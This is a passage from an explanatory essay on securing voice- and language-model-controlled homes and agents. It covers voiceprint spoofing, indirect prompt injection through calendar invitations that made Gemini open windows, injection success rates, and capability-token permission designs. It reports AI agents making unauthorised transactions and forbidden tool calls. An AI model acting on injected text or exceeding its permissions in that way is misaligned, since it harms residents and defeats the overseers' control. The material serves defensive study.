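Microsoft has gone the other way, buying Nuance, then the dominant supplier, in 2022. AI Incident Database's *Incident 428* names Nuance as the developer of the HSBC system that the twin got past, and Cyber Daily's *Free voice AI can be used for Centrelink fraud* names it as Centrelink's supplier. Smallman expected the old Nuance product to fade, but in August 2026 Microsoft announced a new voice check for call centres, due on 15 September. It also works when the caller is talking to an AI agent. Microsoft's *Dynamics 365 Contact Center* (2026) lists "secure self-service transactions" among its uses, with optional one-time passwords. Voiceprints are therefore moving from calls with bank staff to calls with AI agents that can act on what they hear.

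### The case for keeping the check

Santander, Lloyds and Halifax all claimed only that voice recognition is better than "knowledge-based" checks, which ask questions whose answers a customer has to remember. Some evidence supports this. HSBC UK (2021) reported that Voice ID had kept almost £249 million from fraudsters in a year, and that attempted telephone fraud had halved. However, the bank was assessing its own system, without a comparison group, and before voice cloning became cheap. Lloyds also reported a significant fall in phone fraud, and said in 2023 that it had seen no case of a synthetic voice being used to defraud a customer. Vice concluded that most consumers, except perhaps public figures, were probably better off with voice ID.

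Voice recognition looks stronger than it is when compared with security questions, though, because security questions are so weak. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* also forbids agencies to ask users security questions, such as the name of a first pet, when they set up a password. A bank that replaces security questions with voice recognition has improved its security but still falls short of NIST's standard.

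Suppliers have added several kinds of protection, including detectors that look for traces cloning software leaves in synthetic speech. Charles Schwab says deepfakes are "no match" for its technology. Amazon's product gave each caller a second score, from 0 to 100, for the likelihood of a faked voice, according to AWS's *VoiceSpoofingRisk*. A second score needs its own threshold, which involves the same trade-off between wrongly accepting and wrongly refusing callers. If the voiceprint check and the clone detector each wrongly refuse the owner 5 per cent of the time, independently, she will be refused almost 10 per cent of the time. The detector also has to catch clones made by software whose output its designers have never heard. A customer would need to know what share of current clones get past both checks at the settings the bank actually uses. Neither HSBC nor Services Australia gives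 that figure alongside its assurances.

Replay detection deals with recordings of the real person. NIST defines a login as replay-resistant if an attacker can't practically succeed by recording an earlier login and playing it back. Passwords fail this test because they are the same every time, as is the spoken phrase "my voice is my password". An operator could ask for a different phrase on each call. That would make an old recording useless, but it would do little against a clone, which can say any words its maker types. Vahl and her colleagues had fun typing words for a clone to say.

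Device signals add much more protection. FF News' *Santander makes telephone banking more convenient than ever* describes how Santander combines the voice with the customer's registered phone number. A criminal would therefore have had to steal Vahl's phone. This check stops a stranger abroad who has only a clip from the internet, but not a thief with an unlocked phone. A number can also move to another device, and NIST tells agencies to watch for changed SIM cards and transferred numbers before they send a code by phone. HSBC offers a check that needs no voice, in which the customer logs in to the bank's app during the call and confirms or rejects the request.

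Many defenders therefore recommend voice as one signal among several, and there is a simple way to work out what it contributes. By Bayes' rule, a match multiplies the odds that the caller is the owner by

P(match | owner) ÷ P(match | impostor)

With the invented figures and a threshold of 50, this ratio is 97.7 ÷ 2.3, or about 43, if the only likely impostor is a stranger using his own voice. If the likely impostor has a clone, it is 97.7 ÷ 93, or about 1.05. A match is therefore strong evidence against the first kind of attacker but almost none against the second, and the operator can't tell from the software's score which kind is calling.

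A voice mismatch remains more useful than a match. Someone who steals a phone in the street may well have no recording of the owner, so a voice that sounds wrong is a good reason to ask for another form of identification. Used only this way, the check can make a system more cautious but can't unlock anything, so it is compatible with the strict rule. Some firms already come close to this. Vanguard lists voice verification among its security tools but makes temporary security codes compulsory. In its original announcement, Schwab wrote "No more PINs" but noted that higher-risk transactions might still need one.

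### The right voice and the wrong action

Even if all of these problems were solved and software could identify a living speaker without error, recognising the speaker would not be enough to authorise an action. In the notation of Wang and colleagues, the estimated speaker ŝ would always equal the true one, but the policy P also depends on the addressee d̂ and the requested operation *u*, and identifying the speaker doesn't determine either. For example, an owner on the phone to her sister might say "so I told him, just unlock the front door". The software would correctly identify her as a living speaker in the room, but she has not approved unlocking the door.

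An attacker can also change the operation after she says it. In IBM's *Audio-jacking*, researchers intercepted a live conversation and used a clone of the speaker's voice to replace only certain words, so that whenever someone mentioned a bank account, the listener heard a different number. The researchers point out that a conversation faked from beginning to end is relatively easy to detect, but almost all the speech in theirs was genuine. A flawless detector would catch the substituted digits, but only if it checked every word, not just the greeting. It would not help against the tampered transcription models of Krčo and colleagues, which add the false request only after the sound has become text.

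Even when a system identifies the right speaker and transcribes their words accurately, someone else may have manipulated them into the decision. Mitchell considers the biggest danger of synthetic speech to be a call in which a supposed bank employee persuades a vulnerable customer to reveal credentials or authorize a payment. Seth (2026), in *When your voice is no longer proof*, describes a case from Kolkata in which a 67-year-old man heard an acquaintance's voice ask for hospital money and sent 95,990 rupees within the hour. The acquaintance had never called. If the man had given the order to his bank by voice, speaker verification would have correctly approved it because he was the customer. Better speaker verification can't prevent this, so the bank would need some other reason to pause, such as a new recipient or an unusual amount.

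Phone services also typically check the voice only once, at the start, and then treat the rest of the call as the customer's. After Joe Simmons passed one check, the bank offered him transfers. Chase's approach goes further by recognising people while they talk about something else, without requiring a deliberate act of approval. NIST calls this missing requirement "authentication intent", which means that the person must respond explicitly to each request to authenticate. Even an explicit response shows only that the person meant to identify themselves. To show that they approved a payment or the opening of a door, a system would also need a record linking their response to that action, including the time and the amount or door.

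Such a record also matters after something has gone wrong. Vladimiro Sassone, a security researcher at Southampton, asked the BBC in 2017 how a customer could prove that a mimic or software had used her account, "especially if the bank is claiming the system is perfect". A customer whose bank card is stolen can at least show that it is missing, but if her voice is cloned, she still has it, and the bank's log shows a match.

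## Can a language model tell its owner's orders from other text?

Even if the voice check works and the transcript is accurate, other people's words reach the language model along with the owner's. When she asks what is on her calendar, the assistant fetches a list partly written by anyone who has sent her an invitation. An agent that reads email, web pages and shared files takes in far more text from strangers. Models have become much better at distinguishing this text from their owners' requests, but they rely on learned judgement, which is sometimes wrong. In 2025, for example, three researchers used a calendar invitation to make an assistant open the windows of a flat.

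### Everything arrives as one sequence

A language model works on tokens, which are numbers that stand for words or pieces of words. Before each reply, the software around the model puts together one long sequence of them. It contains the operator's standing instructions, the conversation so far, the owner's latest message and whatever the tools have returned. From the whole sequence, the model calculates a probability for every token that could come next:

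P(next token) = f(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ)

The software picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the calculation. The model produces a tool call the same way, as a sequence of tokens in a format that the software recognises and executes. A line in a stranger's email can therefore make the command "open the window" more probable, just as the owner's sentence can, because the calculation uses the tokens of both.

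The software uses special tokens to label where the user's message begins and where a tool result starts, and a careful platform stops outsiders from inserting those tokens. But the labels are also just entries in the sequence. They have an effect because the model's training included many examples in which text after a tool-result label was treated as information rather than as orders. For a label to be binding, the model would have to give a forbidden tool call a probability of zero whatever a stranger wrote, and training can only lower that probability on the examples it includes.

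Database programmers faced a similar problem when customers typed commands into boxes meant for names. They solved it by sending the command and the name separately, so that the database never runs the name as a command. An ordinary language model receives its owner's orders and all other text through a single input.

Training a model never to follow instructions in outside text would rule out many useful requests. An owner might say, "Read the plumber's email and do what he needs before he comes." If the email asks for the boiler to be off by nine, she wants the agent to switch it off. If it also asks for the alarm code, she probably wants the agent to check with her first. If she had asked only for a summary, the agent should not act on either request. Whether a sentence counts as an order depends on its meaning and on what the owner asked for, so developers leave the decision to the model.

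### An invitation that opened the windows

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, attacked three assistants built on Google's Gemini models: the web application, the mobile application and Google Assistant. They used only their own accounts. Their imagined attacker has ordinary computer skills and knows the victim's email address. He sends her an email, calendar invitation or shared document with instructions for the assistant in the title. The attack begins only when she asks the assistant about her messages or meetings, which many people do every day.

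Google had anticipated part of the danger. In these assistants, a central model plans the work and calls on specialised agents for the calendar, the home, and the phone's other applications. These agents can't launch one another, and each keeps its working text private. However, they send their output to the central model, and a list of meetings includes the titles. The calendar agent therefore passed the stranger's instructions to the one component that could call all the others. Gemini then used its own authority on something an outsider had named, as Hardy's compiler had done.

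In the home tests, the researchers opened the windows, switched on the boiler and turned on the lights in the apartment. The hidden instructions took effect only at the owner's next polite reply after Gemini read out the meetings. When she said "thanks", the assistant operated the window.

That delay matters more here than the choice of appliance. A perfect voice check would have accepted the speaker, because she was the real owner talking to her own assistant. She sincerely thanked it for reading out her calendar, but it treated her thanks as consent to something she had never heard of. The attack also did not break the strict rule, because Gemini already had permission to open the windows.

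The study covers 14 scenarios, which Nassi and colleagues rated with a method adapted from a car-security standard:

| Risk | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Critical | Opening windows; streaming video of the user over Zoom; stealing emails; a worm that spreads by email |
| Very high | Stealing details of meetings; phishing |
| High | Abusive speech; switching on the boiler; turning lights on or off; locating the user |
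| Medium | Spam; deleting or adding calendar events; downloading a file to the phone |
| Low | Disinformation |

The researchers didn't build the worm, and for disinformation they relied on someone else's earlier demonstration. They report that 73 per cent of the threats pose a high to critical risk, but their list puts ten of 14 in that range, which is 71 per cent.

These ratings combine the damage an attack could do with a score for how easy it is to carry out. They don't include a measured success rate, and the paper gives none. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a later analysis of the same attack, notes that activation isn't guaranteed, because the assistant has to retrieve the poisoned event first. Users can also set Google Calendar to add invitations only from people they know. That would stop many strangers, but not a former friend or a jealous spouse, and Nassi and colleagues expect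 most people to keep the default setting.

The researchers reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025 and agreed to wait 90 days while it worked on fixes. Google extended its requests for confirmation to risky operations, including device control, and improved its detection of unsafe links. It also added a classifier, a separate model that filters out malicious instructions. It then reran the original attacks, with many variations, and reported that the defences held. Google called the scenarios "theoretical" in its statement, although the researchers had filmed the attacks. Nassi and colleagues estimate that a full set of defences would lower the risk from opened windows from critical to medium, but they based this on rescoring the attack without testing it again.

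Asking the owner to confirm is the most useful of these fixes for a window or a door. A classifier has to recognise the attack to stop it, but a question such as "Open the bedroom window?" lets the owner refuse even if every other defence has failed.

### Ranking instructions by source

Developers also train models to give different sources different weight. OpenAI introduced this method in 2024 under the name "instruction hierarchy". The operator's instructions rank highest, followed by the user's, with tool results at the bottom. Training uses conversations in which a lower-ranked text conflicts with a higher-ranked one, and rewards the model for following the higher-ranked one. In the calendar case, the event title would rank lowest, so the model should follow the owner's request if the two conflict.

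*Large-Scale RL Improves Instruction Hierarchy on Frontier LLMs* (2026) reports a newer version of this training, which uses tasks that ordinary Python code can grade. When the operator supplied a safety policy, the training cut unsafe behaviour in a small model, GPT-5-Mini, from 6.6 to 0.7 per cent. The model's scores on conflicts between ranks, published by OpenAI on a scale where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.84 to 0.95 for operator against user and from 0.83 to 0.95 for developer against user, but stayed at 0.86 for operator against developer. The model also did better on a test of unnecessary refusals, but people might like it a little less, since its win rate in chat against an older model fell from 0.71 to 0.66.

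Google DeepMind (2025) used similar training. It had an automated attacker generate realistic injections aimed at sensitive information, then trained Gemini to ignore them and carry out the user's original request. This lowered the attack success rate with little loss of performance on normal tasks. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* describes a test programme that runs adaptive attacks continuously against past, current and future versions of the model.

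Ranking by source leaves a serious gap in a house because it ranks the channels through which text arrives, not the people who produce it. A shout through the letterbox reaches the model as the user's message, with the user's rank. The false transfer requests from the tampered speech model of Krčo and colleagues arrived with the same rank. A model that followed its ranking perfectly would have no reason to refuse either.

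### How often attacks worked in 2026

Developers now publish some of their prompt-injection results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Several cards include tests by Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking AI systems. Its benchmark places instructions in untrusted content and measures how often at least one attack succeeds within a fixed number of attempts. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat's account of Anthropic's February card, and those for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The figures for both OpenAI models come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

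| Model | Setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, no added safeguards | 17.8% on one attempt, 78.6% within 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, with safeguards | 57.1% within 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment | 0% in 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan | 5.5% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | 2.0% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Web browser, 129 scenarios | 0% |
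| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan | 27.0% within 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan | 8.5% within 15 |

The two companies may have used different editions of the Gray Swan test, so comparing each model with its predecessor is safer than comparing it with its rival. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 shows that the model did at least as well as Opus 5 on every injection test in the card. Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.2.

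OpenAI's own tests gave higher scores than Gray Swan's. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of indirect attacks, which arrive in outside content, up from 96.23 per cent. It also resisted 99.99 per cent of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the operator. But OpenAI used its automated attacker, GPT-Red, in both the training and these tests, so Gray Swan's results are probably a better guide to how the model would handle an unfamiliar attacker. The figure for direct attacks has little relevance to a smart home, where the danger comes mainly from outsiders' text. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that the earlier model also resisted attacks in chat better than those that came through tools.

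Google's public accounts of Gemini deal mostly with methods. Google says that instructions can be hidden in calendar invitations, among other places, and describes several layers of defence. In a later account, it explains how its teams search for new attacks. Without a comparable success rate, a householder can't tell whether an assistant based on Gemini would do better or worse than the models in the table.

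Defences usually work better against a fixed list of known attacks than against people who can see what failed and try something else.

### Will better models solve the problem?

Anthropic's and OpenAI's results support the view that they will. From one model to the next, the Gray Swan rate fell by almost two-thirds at Anthropic and by more than two-thirds at OpenAI. If OpenAI repeated that improvement four more times, its rate within 15 attempts would fall below 0.1 per cent. Anthropic's Boris Cherny, quoted in Willison (2026), found Opus 5's resistance more exciting than any of its capability scores. In December 2025, OpenAI was still warning that prompt injection was unlikely to disappear soon, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025). Views of these attacks formed in 2024 or 2025 now need revising.

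The model could still be vulnerable to some attacks, even though none succeeded in the 129 scenarios. If the scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, a model with a true failure rate as high as 2.3 per cent would still stop all 129 one time in twenty, since 0.977¹²⁹ is about 0.05. The sample wasn't random, because the people who chose the scenarios couldn't include attacks that nobody had thought of yet. The same model let some attacks through on Gray Swan's test.

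Newer models are also not always safer. VentureBeat reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.963 on OpenAI's test of known attacks through connected services, down from 0.998 for GPT-5.4, and that Claude Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7 on coding. The company behind an assistant may replace the model several times during the ten years a device stays on a front door, and each replacement could change how easily a stranger's email opens the door, even if the owner changes nothing.

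A model can also exceed its orders without any instructions from an outsider. OpenAI tested its models in realistic workplace software with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, and counted unintended outcomes. It ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, a written instruction that tells the model when to stop and ask the user. The policy cut unauthorised transactions from 38.0 to 7.4 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 6.8 to 4.3 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI made these cases difficult on purpose, so the rates don't describe ordinary use. They show how much a written rule can influence a model, but even with the rule, the newer model still made unauthorised transactions.

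### One attempt and a hundred

A failure rate per attempt reveals little until one knows how many attempts an attacker gets. The formula for repeated attempts at a voice check applies here too. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, all *n* fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 1 per cent and *n* = 100, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so the attacker has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The second row below uses GPT-6 Astra's failure rate in OpenAI's test of indirect attacks, and the third uses an invented rate about twenty times lower.

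| Success rate per attempt | 15 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.21% | 3.1% | 19% | 88% |
| 0.01% | 0.15% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

An attacker could plausibly make a thousand attempts by email, but not by shouting at a house or aiming a laser at it. Smart locks can also stop accepting PINs after too many wrong ones, but an assistant can't count attacks it doesn't recognise.

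Real attempts are rarely independent. If some situations are vulnerable and others are not, repeating an attack helps less than the formula predicts. In the extreme case, if an attack always works in 1 per cent of homes and never in the rest, a hundred attempts on one home have the same 1 per cent chance of success as a single attempt. The results for Claude Opus 4.6 show part of this effect. Attacks succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time on a single attempt and 78.6 per cent of the time within 200 attempts. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have reached 78.6 per cent by about the eighth, and success within 200 would have been practically certain.

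The formula overstates the risk from a crude attack that someone repeats blindly, but it understates the risk from a patient attacker who learns from each failure. Suppose an attacker has a 1 per cent chance on each of his first ten attempts and learns enough from them to have a 10 per cent chance on each of the next ten. His chance of succeeding at least once in the 20 attempts is then about 68 per cent, compared with 18 per cent if he had learned nothing. A developer's average rate doesn't show which kind of attacker a particular household will face.

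Independence hardly matters to a criminal who doesn't mind which house he gets into. If he sends one message to each of 10,000 homes and the average success rate is 0.21 per cent, the expected number of successes is 21, however the vulnerable homes are distributed. Unlike a thief who wants money or emails, though, he needs to know which doors have opened and to be near one of them.

### A boiler and a front door

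The same failure rate can be good enough for one action and far too high for another. If a household receives 100 hostile messages in a year and each has a 0.21 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 19 per cent. If a successful message turns on a lamp, the owner switches it off and has lost perhaps ten pence of electricity, so the expected loss is about two pence a year, which is too little to justify giving up a convenient assistant. If it opens the front door to a burglar who takes £3,000 worth of goods, the expected loss is about £570 a year, before counting any danger to the people inside. The prices and the number of messages are invented, but no realistic figures would bring the two losses close together.

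The risk from switching on a boiler falls between that of the lamp and that of the door. Nassi and colleagues rated its effect on safety as moderate and its cost as minor, partly because an owner who is away might not notice for hours or days. The boiler is easy to switch off again, and a notification would alert the owner sooner. For such chores, it is reasonable to use a model that rarely confuses a stranger's text with its owner's request, provided there is a record of what it did and a way to undo it.

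The researchers rated the operational impact of opening a window as minor, because it is easy to close again, but rated the safety impact as severe, because a burglar could climb in. Closing the window afterwards would not undo the burglary, so doors and windows should not be grouped by how easy they are to close. Training will probably keep reducing the chance that a model opens a window by mistake, which is worthwhile. But as long as the model's output alone is enough to unlock the window, an attacker can keep sending messages until one works.

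## How can a request be kept apart from the permission to carry it out?

Designers can assume that a language model will sometimes produce the wrong request, and build the rest of the system so that a request has no effect without a separate permission. The model still turns "let the courier in at two" into a precise request to open a particular door. Ordinary software then checks for a permission that covers the request, and the door stays locked if there is none. Hardy proposed much the same remedy for the Tymshare compiler. In 2026 several research groups tested versions of it for language-model agents, and most of their systems blocked nearly all the attacks they faced. The resulting loss of completed work ranged from slight to severe.

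### Propose, grant, verify, act

Suppose an AI assistant runs the entry system of a block of flats, and a resident who is expecting a parcel tells it, "Let the courier in at two." Her request goes through four steps:

1. The model proposes a structured action, with separate fields for the operation, the door, the visitor and the time.
2. A person with the right to admit visitors, or a rule that such a person wrote earlier, grants the action. A signing service then issues a capability token for it.
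3. When the courier arrives, a verifier in the door controller checks the token against what he is trying to do.
4. If every check passes, the motor draws the bolt.

The model takes part only in the first step, so a stranger who confuses it can change what it proposes but not what the door accepts. This works only if the model never holds the key that signs tokens. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026) proposes keeping keys in a secure module outside the model's context. The module returns signed results but never the key, so an injected instruction can't make the model reveal it.

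The grant must also come from outside the conversation. If the assistant could obtain a signature because its microphone heard somebody say "yes", anyone in the lobby could issue tokens, and the verifier would accept them all. The resident might instead approve the action on her unlocked phone, on a screen that shows the door and the time. (Payment protocols for agents record a comparable approval in a signed mandate.)

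Putting the token in the model's prompt and telling the model not to act without one is only advisory, according to *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026), because the model can ignore the instruction. In one test with a forged record in the context, GPT-4.1-mini attempted a forbidden call 99.4 per cent of the time and GPT-5.1 did so every time, while Claude Haiku 4.5 never did. A gate outside the model rejected every unauthorized call, whichever model made it.

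### One door, once, between 14:00 and 14:10

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a permission system whose tokens have most of the fields a lobby door would need. The courier's token below adds a start time and leaves out some fields that matter more to software, such as the agent's declared purpose.

| Field | Courier's token | What the verifier compares it with |
|---|---|---|
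| Token number | 58213 | List of revoked tokens, count of past uses |
| Action | Open | The command the door has received |
| Resource | Lobby door | The door's own identity |
| Holder | Public key of the courier's phone | The phone's reply to a challenge |
| Valid from | 14:00 | The door's clock |
| Expires | 14:10 | The door's clock |
| Uses | 1 | Count of past uses |
| Further delegation | None | Whether anyone has passed the token on |
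| Signature | Covers all the fields above | The building's public key |

The signing service makes the signature with a private key that it keeps to itself. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the fields are exactly as the service signed them, without having to contact it. The door opens only if all of these conditions hold:

open ⇔ S ∧ A ∧ R ∧ H ∧ (14:00 ≤ *t* < 14:10) ∧ (*n* < 1) ∧ ¬V

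The formula has no term for what anyone says. S means that the signature is valid, A that the action matches, R that the door matches, and H that the phone has proved it is the token's holder. In addition, *t* is the time, *n* is the number of earlier uses, and V means that someone has revoked the token.

At 14:03 the courier tries the bicycle store beside the lobby. The signature, holder and time checks pass, but the resource check fails because the token is for the lobby door. At 14:05 he opens the lobby door, and the verifier raises *n* from 0 to 1. He returns at 14:07 with a second parcel, and the check on remaining uses fails.

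Suppose instead that traffic delays him and he first reaches the lobby at 14:12. His token is unused but has expired, so the time check stops him. He can truthfully tell the intercom that the resident is expecting him, and its model may well classify the claim as true. The model can then propose a new token for her to approve, but it can't extend the old one.

If the courier changes 14:10 to 14:30 in his copy, the signature no longer matches. If a thief copies the token to another phone, the holder check fails. Subramanian and Sengupta describe the usual method for this check, in which the verifier sends a random string and the holder must sign it with a private key. Without this step, the token would work for anyone with a copy.

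The verifier should record each use of a token before the bolt moves, because otherwise two requests arriving together might both pass. If the power fails between the record and the movement, the courier is left outside with a spent token, which is inconvenient but safe. In the tests for *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, the software refused all 452 immediate attempts to reuse single-use tokens. It did so within one running program, which is easier than keeping a shared count across several doors.

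Revocation involves a harder choice. If the door checks everything itself, it keeps working when the network is down, but it will still accept the courier's token after the resident cancels the visit at 14:02. Checking with a server would catch the cancellation, but it adds a delay and requires a connection. Subramanian and Sengupta consider the delay acceptable in most cases. The choice matters less when tokens are short-lived, since the courier's would expire at 14:10 anyway.

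### Passing a token on

The resident may not know which driver will come. The building could therefore issue the token to the courier company's dispatch agent, which would pass it to a driver. Under AgentCap's rules, an agent can only hand on authority that is no wider than its own. If its token has action *a*, resource *r*, *b* permitted uses, expiry *e* and *d* further delegations allowed, the new token must satisfy

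*a*′ = *a*,  *r*′ = *r*,  *b*′ ≤ *b*,  *e*′ ≤ *e*,  *d*′ < *d*

Suppose the company's token allows one entry before 14:10 and one further delegation. The driver's token can allow one entry before 14:08 but no delegation, so he can't pass it to a friend. If an injected email causes the dispatch agent to issue him a token for every door until evening, the verifier rejects it because it allows more than the company's token does.

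Each agent in the chain signs the token it passes on. The verifier starts with the driver's token and works back to the building's, checking the signature, limits and revocation status at every step. Cancelling the company's token therefore cancels the driver's too. In Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's controlled tests, the system rejected all nine attempts to widen delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session.

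Because a new token must name the same resource as the original, a caretaker's agent with a token for "all doors" can't hand on one for the lobby alone. The building therefore has to issue a separate token for each door from the start. The inequalities also limit each new token separately, so a dispatcher with one permitted entry could give two drivers one entry each without violating any inequality. To prevent this, the door also has to count every use against the original token.

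Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao credit macaroons, a 2014 design by Birgisson and colleagues for web services, with the idea of credentials that holders can narrow. A macaroon works like a browser cookie with conditions attached. Anyone who holds one can add a condition, such as an earlier expiry, before passing it on, but can't remove the conditions already there.

### Who writes the permission?

The courier's token was simple because a person chose the door and the time. An agent that handles email and files may make hundreds of tool calls a day, and nobody will approve each one on a phone. Its permissions have to be written in advance, and the designs differ most in who or what writes them.

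In AgentCap, a developer writes rules for each tool. The sample rule for sending money makes a token valid for 30 seconds and one payment, and requires the agent to have already obtained permission to check the balance. The agent must also declare a purpose from an approved list. That declaration proves little because the model writes it. Checking where sensitive values came from is more useful. A payment can go to a recipient named in the user's task, but not to one who appears only in a document the agent has read.

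AgentCap also keeps a trust score for each agent. By default the score starts at 0.8, and each refused or abnormal call multiplies it by 0.7. After three such calls in a row, the score falls to about 0.27, which is below the limit of 0.3, so the agent loses all its permissions.

Mandatory access control, an older approach from operating systems, applies an administrator's labels and rules to every program. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, adapted it to agents and tested it on a smart lock. In their example, a user installs a third-party web-search agent, which asks a trusted lock agent to open the front door. Without protection, the lock agent opens it. The defence records the path from the search agent through the lock agent to the unlocking tool. One of its rules forbids any path from an unverified agent to a sensitive tool,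 so the door stays shut.

This system allows any action that no rule covers, which is the wrong default for a lock. If someone mistakenly labels an unlocking tool "low sensitivity", unverified agents can use it. Ji and colleagues had a language model draft the labels and people correct them. When a rule requires the system to ask the user, the system also offers an option to "always allow this pattern", so one hurried tap can create a permanent exception.

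In IntentCap, the system Zheng and colleagues tested on replayed events, the language model drafts a permission using four sources: the user, the workflow instructions, the tool descriptions and the tools' output. Each source can fill only certain fields. If a user asks for an issue report in a named software repository, hidden text in a PDF can affect the body of the report but can't change which repository receives it. At the lobby, a message from the courier could supply a parcel number but couldn't specify the door.

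CaMeL, a 2025 design, has a model write the whole plan before the system reads anyone else's text, so text in an email can't add a step. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes how a privileged model sees only the user's request and writes the plan as a program, while a quarantined model reads emails and web pages and returns values for the program to use. A restricted interpreter runs the program and, according to *ToolFence* (2026), tracks where each value came from.

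Injected text can still change a value the agent uses. Ji and colleagues had an owner ask a CaMeL agent to give her daughter access to the front door, using an ID from a recent message. An attacker had added text to the message that replaced the ID, so the agent gave access to the wrong person even though it followed the right plan.

A rule about where the ID came from could have prevented this. AgentCap's check, for example, would reject an ID that appeared only in an untrusted message. It would also reject the daughter's real ID if it arrived the same way, so the owner would have to choose her daughter from a saved list. That inconvenience seems acceptable for a front door, but applying the same strictness to a whole day's work makes an agent much less useful.

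CaMeL can enforce rules of this kind. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that in repeated tests, some attacks succeeded with the rules switched off. With the rules on, every attack failed, but the agent's usefulness collapsed. In two of the trials without rules, the task was to read a file and follow its instructions. The privileged model wrote a loop that would run any tool the file named, so whoever wrote the file could choose which tools the agent ran.

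Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer screen, but left out its rules about data values. The adapted agents kept up to 57 per cent of the performance of leading models. A fake cookie notice could still make such an agent follow the wrong branch of its own plan.

The last design, from Chen's *Insuring Every Action* (2026), makes a cautious upper estimate of the loss an action might cause and sets that amount aside from a fixed budget. If the budget can't cover it, the agent gets a safer substitute, such as a draft for a person to approve. In Chen's simulation of five customer-service cases, the average loss was $302 with no limits. With a budget of 400 units, the agent got 63 per cent of the authority it asked for and the average loss fell to $52, but with a budget of 1,000 it got all the authority it asked for and the loss returned to $302.

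Budgets suit refunds because the harm is already measured in money. To use a budget for lobby access, someone would have to put a figure on the harm of admitting a stranger, and a generous budget could then allow the stranger in.

| Design | Who writes the permission | What the system checks | Measured security | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCap | A developer, for each tool | Purpose, prior steps, source of sensitive values | Attacks fell from 33.2% to 0% (GPT-5.4) and from 45.6% to 5.1% (GPT-4o) | 7.2 and 3.1 points fewer ordinary tasks completed |
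| IntentCap | A language model, within the user's selections | Whether each field came from the right source | No unsafe approvals in 3,746 replayed events | Failed 2 of 2,556 checks on ordinary actions |
| CaMeL | A language model that sees only the user's request, plus rules | Order of steps, source of values | Every attack failed with the rules on | Usefulness collapsed with the rules on |
| Mandatory access control | An administrator, through labels and rules | Path of information into each tool | Attacks fell from 39.1% to 0% | Correct tool calls fell from 73.0% to 68.3% |
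| Risk-budget tokens | A contract that sets prices and a budget | Whether the possible loss fits the budget | Average loss fell from $302 to $52 | 37% of requested authority withheld |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because they come from different models and tests. IntentCap's replays are the least like ordinary use. Zheng and colleagues have not yet measured complete attacks or the delay their checks add. Chen's row comes from a small simulation at one chosen budget.

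AgentCap's results come from complete tasks, but the researchers ran each test only once and wrote the rules from the benchmark's own tools and task descriptions. People in a real household will make requests that no developer has listed. The model itself also partly explains why no attack on GPT-5.4 succeeded. Under the same rules, some attacks on GPT-4o succeeded because the rules left certain values or sources unprotected. Others succeeded because they aimed only to make the model write something, which no tool check can stop. Both weaknesses remained when GPT-5.4 ran, but no attack successfully exploited them.

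The checks themselves take almost no time. In AgentCap, each measured step took less than a fifth of a millisecond. But CaMeL was much slower than simple filters in the *ToolFence* tests, partly because its model has to write a longer program.

### The approved action and the one that ran

A system can carry out a different action from the one a person approved. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, found this fault in a system designed to prevent it. In that system, which controls what an agent can do on a Windows computer, a planner drafts actions, a gate approves or refuses them, an executor runs them and an auditor reviews the records.

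At first the gate checked only a description of the agent's intended action. The agent could obtain approval, replace the file containing the commands, and have the executor run the replacement. In a live test of seven versions of this trick, two deleted a decoy file. Jing then tied each approval to the exact bytes of the approved file, and none of the seven ran. In the lobby, the same flaw would let an agent get approval for "the courier's visit" and later use it for the bicycle store.

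A separate fault let an agent use an approval twice. The system blocked 77.8 per cent of these replays until Jing made each approval valid for a single use, after which it blocked all of them. Jing found both faults only by running the attacks. Reviewing the design had revealed neither, and the reusable approval had appeared in the ordinary results as a passed test.

Ma and Schmid (2026), in *SecureClaw*, describe a system that provides the same protection with a keyed hash, a short code that only someone with a secret key can compute. Let ρ be the full request, including the action, the caller, the session and all the details. The system arranges these in a fixed order and computes

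*h* = HMAC(*k*, ρ)

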